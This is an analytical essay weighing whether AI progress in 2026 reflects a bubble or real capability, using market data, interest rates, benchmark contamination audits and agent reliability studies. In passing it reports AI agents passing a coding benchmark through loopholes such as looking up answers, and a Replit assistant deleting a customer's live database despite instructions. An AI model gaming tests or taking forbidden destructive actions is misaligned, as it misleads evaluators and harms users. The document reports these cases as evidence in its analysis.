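In a bubble, people pay more for an asset than its likely earnings justify, usually because they expect to sell it for even more or because everyone else is buying. In November 2026 many investors seemed to decide that AI was in one. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 4.4% on 5 November, its worst day since April 2025 (AP 2026, *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling*). On 20 November, the day Alpöge announced the Riemann proof, it fell another 3.7%, and Nvidia fell 13.8%. This left the index more than 10%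 below its record of 6 October (Troise and Veiga 2026, *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued*). Anthropic had first sold shares to the public at $83 each. They reached $115.10 on their first day, briefly making the company worth more than $2 trillion, and closed the next day at $88.30.

By 1 December the S&P 500 had recovered to 5.3% below its record, although Nvidia was still down by about a third (AP 2026, *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover*).

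The fall is poor evidence about AI itself. Reporters attributed it to high borrowing costs, worries about a bubble, and midterm elections in which opponents of data-centre construction did well. Nvidia also had a scandal involving its chief executive. Apart from the worries about a bubble, these are reasons to expect fewer or more expensive data centres, and they would apply even if the models were excellent.

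The companies' accounts are better evidence. Chips wear out or become obsolete within years, so companies have to recover their cost quickly. If a company spends 100 on equipment that lasts five years and needs a 10% annual return, it has to earn about 26 a year after paying for electricity and staff. If the equipment lasts three years, it has to earn about 40 a year.

Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft plan to spend about $590 billion in 2026. On the five-year assumption, that spending would have to bring in roughly $156 billion a year. Over the past year, their cloud revenue grew at an annual rate of about $157 billion, before running costs, so the target is demanding but not absurd. The revenue needed is probably lower, because buildings last much longer than five years and some of Amazon's spending goes on warehouses. However, some of Google's cloud growth came from selling its own AI chips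 outright, which brings in money only once per chip. The companies will then need a further increase in revenue to cover their spending in 2027, when the industry expects capex to reach about $1.3 trillion.

Investors have started to ask for results. Alphabet's shares fell more than 12% the day after it reported that cloud revenue had doubled and free cash flow was negative. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) described a similar reaction to Meta's results, which had looked strong at first glance.

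### Railways and telecoms

The bubble reading has two strong historical precedents. One is the railway boom of the 1840s, when British investors rushed to buy shares in new railway companies and Parliament approved thousands of miles of track. Share prices peaked in 1845 and had lost about two-thirds of their value by 1850. Many approved lines were never built, but Britain's network still grew from roughly 2,000 miles to 6,000 in those few years, and the railways changed how the country worked.

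In the late 1990s telecoms companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone then needed. People in the industry repeated a claim that internet traffic was doubling about every hundred days, when it was doubling about once a year. Equipment makers such as Lucent lent customers money to buy their equipment, and lost much of it when the customers failed. WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt in 2002, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell by more than three-quarters from its peak. Wachter and Wachter put telecoms investment at about 1.5% of US GDP at its peak, and AI infrastructure at 2.4% in 2026.

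The companies building data centres today are in better financial shape than the telecoms firms were. Alphabet made a profit of $26.2 billion in the third quarter, although its free cash flow was negative (Rijo 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). But much of what they are building will not last as long. Fibre that lay unused in 2001 could carry video ten years later, whereas a chip made in 2026 will be of little use by 2036. If the money stops, the buildings and power connections will remain, but the chips, which are the most expensive part, will end up as scrap.

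### Why a crash would settle little

Enthusiasts were right about the railways and the internet, but investors in both still lost their money. Share prices depend on which companies will profit, how much and when. Competition can pass most of a technology's benefit to customers, as it did in both cases.

A bubble can also burst without anyone learning that the technology has failed. Suppose a share will be worth 1,000 if AI transforms the economy and nothing if it doesn't. Excited investors who think the chance of transformation is 50% pay 500 for it. If they calm down and lower their estimate to 25%, the price halves. That would be a historic crash, yet investors would still believe there was a one-in-four chance of something as large as the Industrial Revolution. Capital Economics, a consultancy, expects AI's economic benefits to keep growing but thinks the boom in technology shares is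 at a much later stage.

So a crash would not refute the fast-change view. If someone thought a crash by 2029 had a probability of 0.4 on the fast-change view and 0.7 on the deflationary view, the Bayes factor would be 1.75, which is weak evidence for the deflationary view. Rising share prices do not confirm the fast-change view either, since the telecoms companies' shares also rose. Nor does economic growth that comes from building the data centres. BIS, the international bank for central banks, cites estimates that AI investment added about one percentage point to American growth in 2025, but this spending would have counted towards GDP even if the chips had sat unused in a warehouse.

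A crash could still delay fast change by cutting off investment. *AI 2027* attributes about half of current progress to increased computing power, so a long slump in investment should slow AI down considerably. People who expect fast change could then reasonably blame the slump for a missed date, but they could also stretch this excuse too far, for example by claiming in 2030 that a brief dip in 2027 set everything back by ten years. They should say now how much delay a given fall in spending would cause.

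### What interest rates can reveal

In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed looking at bond prices instead, an idea they developed later that year in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon or expect AI to kill everyone. When people save less, there is less money to lend, so real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise. Share prices are less useful here because beneficial AI could raise them, while extinction would make shares worthless.

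The usual formula is

r = ρ + σg

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is how much people discount the future, including their chance of dying, g is the growth rate of the economy, and σ is how strongly people prefer steady consumption to having little now and a lot later. Chow and colleagues set ρ at 1% and σ at 1. If people were certain of 2% growth, the real rate would be 3%. If they were certain of 30% growth, it would be 31%.

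At the end of 2022 the real rate on 30-year American bonds was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded from this that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or the market was badly wrong, in which case anyone who knew better could make a fortune by betting on higher rates. Sceptics took the first view. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) listed high interest rates among the signs to expect if such AI were near.

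Rates have risen since. In March 2026, when the 30-year real rate was 2.75%, Halperin said in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) that he still thought markets were not predicting 30% growth with strong confidence. He added that growth of 5%, astounding by recent standards, would be hard to detect in interest rates. By August the 30-year real rate was about 3%, close to an 18-year high.

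The argument is weaker when investors are unsure. Suppose, in the same formula, that there is a 20% chance that 30% growth starts now and lasts ten years, and an 80% chance that growth stays at 2%. Average expected growth is 7.6%, which suggests a real rate of almost 9%, but the ten-year real rate comes out at only 5.1%. This is because a bond's price depends on how much people will value the money when they get it. After ten years of explosive growth they would be about twenty times richer and would value the payout very little, so they buy bonds mainly for the case where growth stays at 2%. With a 10% chance of explosive growth, the rate is 4.0%, one point higher than with no chance of it. A one-point difference is easy to miss among the other things that move interest rates, so low rates are much stronger evidence against confidence in an imminent explosion than against a one-in-ten chance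 of one.

Chow and colleagues discussed uncertainty and the objection that only a few people might get rich. They replied that the wealthy have the most influence on asset prices, and that growth of 30% could hardly happen without benefiting nearly everyone. Interest rates may also rise only slightly even when people expect fast growth. Wachter and Wachter expect long-run growth of about 7% a year, yet the safe interest rate in their model rises by only about half a percentage point, because the growth is so uncertain that people also want to save in case it fails to arrive.

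Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth mostly gives people more of what they already have, an extra dollar will be worth less to them later. If it brings treatments and products that nobody can buy today, people may want to save for them, so interest rates need not rise.

In the most direct test so far, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined American bond yields around the dates of 30 major model releases by leading laboratories between November 2022 and December 2025. Surprisingly, yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. To check that this was not chance, the paper compared the releases with thousands of randomly chosen sets of dates. The fall was clear for the 17 releases where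 forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their expected date for general AI earlier, and statistically insignificant for the 13 where they moved it later.

Good news about AI therefore seems to lower long-term rates, although by the simple argument it should raise them. Andrews and Farboodi give several possible explanations. Investors might have become less hopeful about growth, or less afraid of catastrophe. AI might enrich people who own shares while people who buy bonds expect to earn less, or it might enrich people who save most of what they get. It might also make the US government more likely to repay its debts, although the price of insurance against a US default showed little sign of this. They think the reaction shows that investors take transformative AI seriously. It may, but if belief in transformative AI can either raise or lower rates, the direction of rates doesn't show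 whether investors believe in it.

The rise in interest rates during 2026 also has several explanations. Analysts at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent increase in long-term yields to AI, mostly through higher expected growth, and thought inflation and government deficits mattered more (The News International 2026, *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher*). Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve, partly blamed borrowing by AI companies (Roytburg 2026, *Warsh says AI hyperscalers are part of why borrowing costs are up*). That borrowing pushes up rates even if no household expects to be richer.

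Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, treated the first week of the November sell-off as a natural experiment. He reasoned that if AI had been pushing yields up, they would have dropped when investors lost faith in data centres. They barely moved, so he concluded that government debt was pushing them up instead. But on 20 November AI shares fell sharply and the ten-year yield dropped from 5.04% to 4.93%. It was back above 5% by early December, and a few days of trading can't show whether AI was pushing yields up.

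Someone who treats capex as the judgement of informed people also has to explain why bond investors, who are risking large sums too, do not seem to expect an explosion. And someone who trusts the bond investors cannot dismiss a $2 trillion valuation for Anthropic as mania without explaining why bond investors are the better judges.

### Telling the two readings apart

Revenue per unit of computing would help most in telling the two views apart. If companies are building for real demand, revenue per chip should hold up as they add more. In a bubble, it would drop because new chips would stand idle or companies would compete for the same customers. Amazon's results show why revenue should be measured per unit of computing rather than per unit of text. Spending by large corporate customers on Bedrock, its service for renting AI models, rose almost sevenfold in a year, while the amount of text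 the service processed rose almost seventeenfold. Customers may therefore be paying less than half as much for each piece of text, though the two figures may not cover the same customers. Amazon knows how much computing the work now needs. A price drop that large would be bad news if the work needs as much computing as before, but fine if newer chips and models do it for a third of the cost.

What happens to older chips would show how long the equipment lasts. In the earlier example, cutting the lifetime from five years to three raised the cash a company needed each year from 26 to 40. If customers in 2028 are still paying good prices to use chips from 2023, the builders' calculations are probably right. If those chips are idle by then, or companies start writing down their value early, the profits companies report today are too high. High prices for old chips could also mean that new ones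 are scarce, so they would be stronger evidence if they held up after supply improved.

A cloud company could publish the share of its order book that comes from firms it has invested in. This would help show how much of the promised future revenue comes from customers who can pay without their suppliers' help. If that share fell while orders grew, there would be much less reason to worry about circular funding.

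Insiders' financing choices are harder to fake than their speeches. Managers who think their company's shares are worth twice the market price would rather borrow than sell them. In the third quarter Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of shares as well as $28.7 billion of notes. This suggests its managers did not think the shares were greatly underpriced, although they may just have wanted to limit the company's debts. Employees of AI companies also choose whether to keep or sell their shares. Many will sell some to buy a house or diversify their savings, so a few sales mean nothing. It would mean more if employees who had seen the unreleased models sold much faster than colleagues who had not.

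## Leaked test questions and score-chasing as the reason benchmark scores rise

Benchmark scores have climbed much faster than sceptics expected, and faster than most optimists expected. In August 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI. Most other forecasters predicted lower scores. Todd (2026) reported in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. Scores on software tests rose just as quickly. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, leading models went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of making changes to real programs.

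These scores fit the normal-technology view but are harder to explain on the deflationary view. People who hold that view often reply that a score can rise without the model getting much better.

### Three ways to raise a score

Benchmark scores can rise through contamination, which happens when a model has partly memorized the test from its training data. This can happen by accident, because many tests use material from the public web and companies train on it. A company can also train its model on thousands of problems that resemble the test. The model then learns a real skill, but perhaps one that only works on that kind of question. A company can also run many tests, or test many versions of a model, and publish the most favorable results.

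These explanations predict different results when models are retested. If contamination raised a score, the score should fall on new questions of the same kind and difficulty, and it should fall most for the models that can reproduce the old ones. If a company trained for the test's format, the score should stay about the same on new questions in that format but fall when someone tests the same skill in another way. If the company reported selectively, outsiders who repeat the tests and count every attempt should get lower scores than it announced.

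There is good evidence of selective reporting. On the website Chatbot Arena, people vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) showed that the site had let a few companies test several private versions of a model and publish only the best score. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the site's scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of its comparisons.

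Scores can also change after publication. TNW counted five figures that OpenAI revised after launching GPT-6 Astra. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay*, reported that some of the changes improved Astra's results while lowering those of Anthropic's models. The changes may have been honest corrections. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, also gives each model's best score at any reasoning setting, which makes every model in the table look better. But it includes tests that Astra lost, such as Humanity's Last Exam, where it scored 57.2% against 65.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Selective reporting also poorly explains a steep rise in scores that an outside group, such as Epoch, measures itself.

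### Rewriting a school arithmetic test

GSM8k is a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. By mid-2024 the top models scored over 95% on it, and many researchers suspected that some of the models had seen the answers. Zhang, Da and colleagues tested this with 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). People wrote all the new problems without help from AI, and the team kept them private.

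Zhang and colleagues checked whether the new problems were harder than the old ones, since that could also explain lower scores on them. When people were shown four old problems and one new one and asked to pick the odd one out, they were right 21.83% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, other people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. Two models that were too old to have seen GSM8k did about equally well on both sets.

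Scores fell by as much as 8% on the new problems, though the leading models hardly dropped. Models that were more likely to produce GSM8k's exact text tended to drop further, which suggests that memorization was part of the cause. But even Phi-2, a small model that dropped by 6%, solved more than half of the new problems. In the Mistral family, only the largest model showed no sign of a drop. The researchers doubted that its maker had cleaned the training data for that model alone. They thought it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen the test.

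*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), a paper from researchers at Apple, used a faster method than writing new problems by hand. It turned 100 GSM8k problems into templates and filled each with new names and numbers 50 times. Of 25 models, 21 did better on the original problems than on the typical new version, compared with about half expected if the originals had no advantage. For GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in the study, the difference was negligible.

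Mirzadeh and colleagues then added to each problem a clause that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer. This cut scores by up to 65%, far more than changing the numbers had. Leaked answers are a poor explanation for such a large drop. It looks more like evidence that the models of 2024 were bad at ignoring distractions. That weakness was a better argument for the deflationary view than contamination was, although companies have long since replaced the models tested.

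### Audits of SWE-bench

Contamination is a bigger worry for SWE-bench Verified, until recently the standard test of AI programming. It consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The model receives a report of the problem and the code as it stood at the time, and passes if its fix satisfies a set of hidden tests. The programmers' original fixes are all public, so a model may have seen them in training.

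In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* described an audit in which GPT-5 prompted three other models about each task for up to 15 turns to draw out anything they had memorized. All three, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, reproduced the original fix or details of the task's text in some cases. Google's model reproduced one task's description and fix from its ID number alone. OpenAI had also noticed that its GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting that the task never asked for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized roughly when the programmers added that setting.

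The same audit also found flawed tasks that had kept scores down. An earlier model, o3, had not consistently solved 138 of the 500 tasks, and 59.4% of those 138 had serious flaws, such as hidden tests that rejected correct fixes. With 82 flawed tasks, a model that had not memorized any answers would probably struggle to score above about 84%. A score far above that would be a reason to suspect leaked answers. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

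A model may recall a fix that it could have produced without the leak, so recall does not show how much the leak changed the score. *LeakScale* (2026) bases its method on this distinction between recall and a leak's effect. A high rate of recall can also be partly guesswork. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench tasks and up to 53% of the time for projects outside the benchmark.

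Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, came closer to measuring the effect by disguising the code so that the task stayed the same but no longer looked familiar to the model. Their software sat between the model and the project and translated names in both directions, so that QuerySet might appear to the model as LedgerSuite. They also reworded the problem reports, changed the order of the code and rewrote the code near the fault without changing what it did.

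| Model | Original tasks solved | Disguised tasks solved | Share of the score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 25% |

The Gemini model attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of a leak. Before the experiment, experts had found clear evidence of recall in more than 65% of the tasks for each model they examined. So most of the tasks had leaked, yet the models kept roughly three quarters of their scores or more. New names caused most of the drop, and rewording the reports caused almost none. The models also had to explore the code much more. On one task, a model took 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same fix.

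The disguise might have made the tasks harder. To check, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 tasks that programmers had created after the model's release. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise, which suggests the disguise didn't make them harder. But if the score had fallen by the same proportion as on the old benchmark, the model would have solved only four or five fewer tasks, and a drop that small could have been offset by chance.

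The true effect of the leak could be larger than the estimate, because a model may remember how a fix works even when every name has changed. It could also be smaller, because the disguise removes legitimate knowledge too. Several tasks come from Django, a popular tool for building websites, and a human expert would also be slower if someone renamed every part of Django overnight. None of the four models was among the most capable of September 2026, so the result for the most capable models could be different.

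OpenAI told developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, then audited that benchmark too. It estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a revision that fixed or removed 480 of the 731 tasks and closed loopholes that had let AI agents pass without solving the problem, for example by looking up the answer. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns that looking up answers online can inflate scores even when a test never leaked into training data.

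After the repair, the leading systems solved almost every task. If flaws and cheating had been the main reason for their high scores, the scores should have dropped. They may still have memorized the answers, however, because the original fixes were public before the companies trained the systems.

### Questions from after the training date

The most direct way to rule out memory is to use questions that did not exist when the model was trained. OpenAI did this with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. The company was concerned that its models' training data included descriptions of the old vulnerabilities, so it built a second version from vulnerabilities dating from June to August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original and 39.0% on the new version. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and 5.5%.

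These drops are far larger than those on GSM1k or the disguised version of SWE-bench, and a sceptic could fairly cite them. But the new vulnerabilities may be harder to exploit, since software makers keep improving their defences. Zhang and colleagues could rule out a difference in difficulty because they tested people and very old models on both sets of questions. OpenAI published no such check, so it is unclear how much of the drop was due to memorisation.

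The new version of ExploitBench is more informative about progress. A leak that helps every model equally inflates all their scores, but it does not make the newer models pull ahead. Contamination can explain a rise over time only if it has grown over time. It may have, because people keep discussing the tests online, but then the gap between newer and older models should shrink on fresh questions. Instead, Astra's lead over Sol grew from 21.5 points on the original version to 33.5 on the new one.

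### How a fresh test changes the odds

Suppose a score jumps on an old public test, and that such a jump had a probability of 0.9 if the fast-change view is right. If the deflationary view is right, a real gain had a probability of 0.2, and contamination had an independent probability of 0.5 of producing the jump. The probability that neither happened is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the jump had a probability of 0.6. The Bayes factor is therefore 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 in favour of fast change.

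Leaked questions cannot raise scores on a fresh test, so the probability of a jump under the deflationary view drops to 0.2, and the Bayes factor rises to 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. A flat score would favor the deflationary view by 0.8/0.1, or 8 to 1.

| Result | Old public test | Fresh test |
|---|---|---|
| The score jumps | 1.5 to 1 for fast change | 4.5 to 1 for fast change |
| The score stays flat | 4 to 1 for the deflationary view | 8 to 1 for the deflationary view |

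Someone who began by giving the two views equal chances would raise the fast-change view to 60% after a jump on the old test, and to 82% after a jump on the fresh one. A flat score on the fresh test would lower it to 11%. (Allowing for contamination on the fast-change view too would barely matter. The jump on the old test would then have a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.9, and the Bayes factor would be about 1.6.)

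A sceptic who attributes higher scores to leaked test questions can treat a rise as weaker evidence against their view, but must also treat the absence of a rise as weaker evidence for it. A test with new questions is more informative whatever the result, so both sides should want one.

A test with fresh questions doesn't rule out the other explanations for a jump in scores. Suppose that, on the deflationary view, there is also a 0.5 probability that the company has trained its model for this test's format. The probability of a jump on fresh questions then rises back to 0.6, and the Bayes factor falls back to 1.5. To get 4.5 again, the tester has to change the format as well as the questions. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) uses "contamination" more broadly, distinguishes at least five kinds, and concludes that a private set of questions addresses only one of them.

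### What contamination can still explain about FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a good place to apply this because its problems are original and nearly all private. A serious complication is that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has the solutions to most of the problems.

Epoch AI withheld some FrontierMath solutions from OpenAI so that it could check for an unfair advantage. If OpenAI had trained its models on the solutions it has, the models should do better on those problems than on the rest. On Tier 4, the hardest group of problems, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 50% of the others, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that a later model, GPT-5.4 Pro, solved 25% and 55% of the same two sets. On the easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions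 OpenAI has and 42% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. But that second group has only 53 problems, so the comparison could miss any advantage much smaller than 15 points.

Scores from a rival company are more convincing. Anthropic does not have the solutions, yet Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% on Tier 4 by OpenAI's own figures, against 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Tier 4 has 41 private problems, so the gap is four problems. Anthropic's model therefore did almost as well without the access OpenAI had.

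Part of the rise from 40% to 94% came from corrections to the benchmark. In June 2026, between those two scores, Epoch replaced it with a corrected version after finding errors in 42% of the problems (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*). Epoch had expected fewer errors. In October 2025, its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* had used an error rate of 10% as a cautious assumption. The correction raised scores generally and left the ranking of models much the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

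For a rough upper limit on this effect, suppose every error caused the test to mark correct answers wrong, and the flawed problems were about as hard as the others. A perfect model would then have scored 58% on the old version, and a model that scored 40% would have scored about 69% on the corrected one. The correction would account for 29 of the 54 points and the models' improvement for the other 25. The real effect was probably smaller, since some errors would not have changed the mark. To the extent that errors hid what the models could do, the score sceptics saw in late 2025 was too low.

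Contamination therefore explains little of the rise, but training on similar problems could explain more. A computer can check the answers to FrontierMath's problems, which makes problems of this kind convenient for training, and AI companies can commission as many as they like.

Leaked answers can't explain a model's success on unsolved problems, because nobody has an answer to leak. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all of them unsolved the month before. The model has to write a proof that software can check line by line, within a budget of $300. It may rely on published methods, as human mathematicians do. Once someone publishes a solution, it can leak into later training data, so Epoch plans to remove such problems when it compares later models.

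GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%, and four other models solved none. Astra solved five with bigger budgets and repeated attempts, which brought the total cost to more than $220,000. By the end of October, people and AI systems had solved 17, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). These successes and the other proofs of open problems that AI produced in 2026 are strong evidence of ability.

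Differences in difficulty could explain the gap between 98% on Tier 4 and 3% here, so the gap alone doesn't show a sceptic that the first score was inflated. Problems that mathematicians have failed to solve for decades are much harder than problems that someone has already solved, and writing a proof in a form that software can check is a large task in itself. For one earlier result, an 18-page proof became 1.2 million lines of code.

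### A clean test of the wrong thing

Even if nobody has seen the questions and every result is public, the test may still measure something other than the ability people care about. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that sites like Chatbot Arena measure how persuasive a model's answers are to typical users, which is weak evidence of how well it would do long and consequential work.

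FrontierMath has the same weakness. Two of GPT-5.2 Pro's solutions were valid but relied on numerical shortcuts that the problems' author had not intended. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one problem apparently by finding a 2011 paper, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work. Finding the right paper is a useful research skill, but not the one the author meant to test.

People have misread FrontierMath scores before. When OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 25%, Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said in a conversation that he expected the model to easily win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, written in early 2025, recalls the conversation and concludes that both people in it had read too much into the score.

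To check whether a gain is specific to one test, we can see whether the same model improved on unrelated tests. The results in OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra are mixed. Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra rose from 37.3% to 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, and from 0.19 to 0.84 on a test of reading printed music. It rose only from 59.9% to 60.3% on LifeSciBench, a biology test, and from 60.9 to 61.2 on a broad index that combines several tests. Training for a single format could not have produced gains in both programming and reading music. But a general improvement in intelligence should have shown up in biology too, unless the biology test, like SWE-bench, has flaws that keep good answers from counting.

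## Unreliability as the reason capable systems change little

Even an honest score on a good test is an average, so it doesn't show whether an agent fails at the same tasks every time, which employers need to know. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan gave the example of an agent that gets 70% of its tasks right. It might get the same 70% right every time, so a firm could hand over those tasks and keep the rest. But if it had a 30% chance of failing at any task, somebody would have to check all of its work. None of the agent benchmarks that Narayanan's group examined could distinguish between these cases.

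Capability is what a system can do, and reliability is how consistently it does it. An agent with a 70% chance of success on each attempt has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but only a 17% chance of succeeding all five times. A mathematician who can check a proof needs only one success, but a bank needs every payment to be correct. AI could therefore solve famous problems and still change ordinary office work very little.

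### How errors add up over a long task

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting n steps right is pⁿ:

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Raising an agent's success rate on each step from 99% to 99.9% would barely change its score on a test of single steps, but it would let the agent do tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), agents often seemed to struggle more with carrying out long sequences of actions than with the skills needed for any single step.

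The formula assumes that errors are unrelated and that any error ruins the task, but real errors tend to cluster. If an agent averages one error per 100-step task and the errors fall at random, 37% of its tasks have none. If it instead misreads the instructions for a fifth of its tasks and makes five errors in each, the average is the same, but 80% of its tasks have none.

Agents can also catch their own mistakes. If an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong but notices and repairs nine in ten of them, its chance of finishing 100 steps correctly rises from 37% to 90%. This works well in programming, where a failed test reveals the mistake, but badly when the misunderstanding that caused an error also hides it, or when nobody can undo the damage. An AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database despite instructions not to. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*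 (2026) counts the ability to recover from errors as a separate part of reliability, and notes that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic.

An agent's failures can be far from random. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every run had been a coin toss, only about 3% of tasks would have had the same result all six times, compared with the two thirds that did.

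Even with a perfect checker and many more attempts, GPT-5 would probably not have solved much more than two thirds of these tasks. But a firm that knew which third of the tasks GPT-5 always got right could have delegated those with little risk.

### The Princeton measurements

Narayanan's group set out to measure reliability separately from accuracy. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku in early 2024 to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026. The models did 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of web research and file handling, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service. (The other 24 airline tasks in τ-bench contained errors.) The group defined 12 measures and sorted them into four dimensions that it took from fields such as aviation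 and nuclear power:

| Dimension | How the group tested it | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency: do repeated runs turn out the same way? | Ran each task five times | Low outcome consistency for all models, and small models often did as well as large ones or better |
| Robustness: do small changes cause failures? | Reworded each task five ways, changed data formats and made tools fail | Most models coped with faulty tools, but many did worse after rewording |
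| Predictability: does the agent know when it has failed? | Asked the agent how confident it was after each task | Stated confidence became more accurate, but on GAIA agents got no better at telling their successes from their failures |
| Safety: how often does the agent break rules, and how badly? | Had another model judge each run | The newest models broke far fewer rules, and wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

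The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety because an average could hide a rare disaster. The paper reports "small improvements" over 24 months, with moderate progress on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. In the talk, Narayanan said accuracy had "shot up dramatically" over about the same period, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

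Agents can fail less often than they did in 2024 without scoring higher on reliability, because the group deliberately separated reliability from accuracy. Its measure of outcome consistency, for example, equals (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that fails every task every time scores a perfect 1, because its results never vary. If a later version succeeds 80% of the time on every task, its score falls to 0.36, although any customer would prefer it. The robustness measures likewise compare each model with its own normal performance. Most models were also close to the maximum on some of these measures, so those scores had little room to rise.

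The study is good evidence that accuracy can improve a lot without making agents much more predictable, but it covers only two benchmarks, with one set-up for each, and predates the strongest models of late 2026.

### METR's time horizons

METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. METR times human experts on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to how long each task takes a person. The horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50% or 80%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the task. The model usually finishes several times faster than a person.

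Requiring 80% success instead of 50% makes the horizon much shorter. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about 5.5. If errors occurred at a constant rate, as in the table of steps, the ratio would be only 3.1. GPT-5's success rate fell more gradually with task length than a constant error rate predicts, presumably because some short tasks were hard for it and some long ones were easy.

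Horizons have grown quickly since. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a 50% horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explained that METR had too few very long tasks to measure such models well. METR added longer tasks in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

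That figure is presumably for 50% success. For 80% success, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026, by converting their scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index into METR's units. The two figures come from different methods, so the gap between them means little. If the ratio between GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons still held, a 40-hour horizon at 50% would correspond to about seven hours at 80%.

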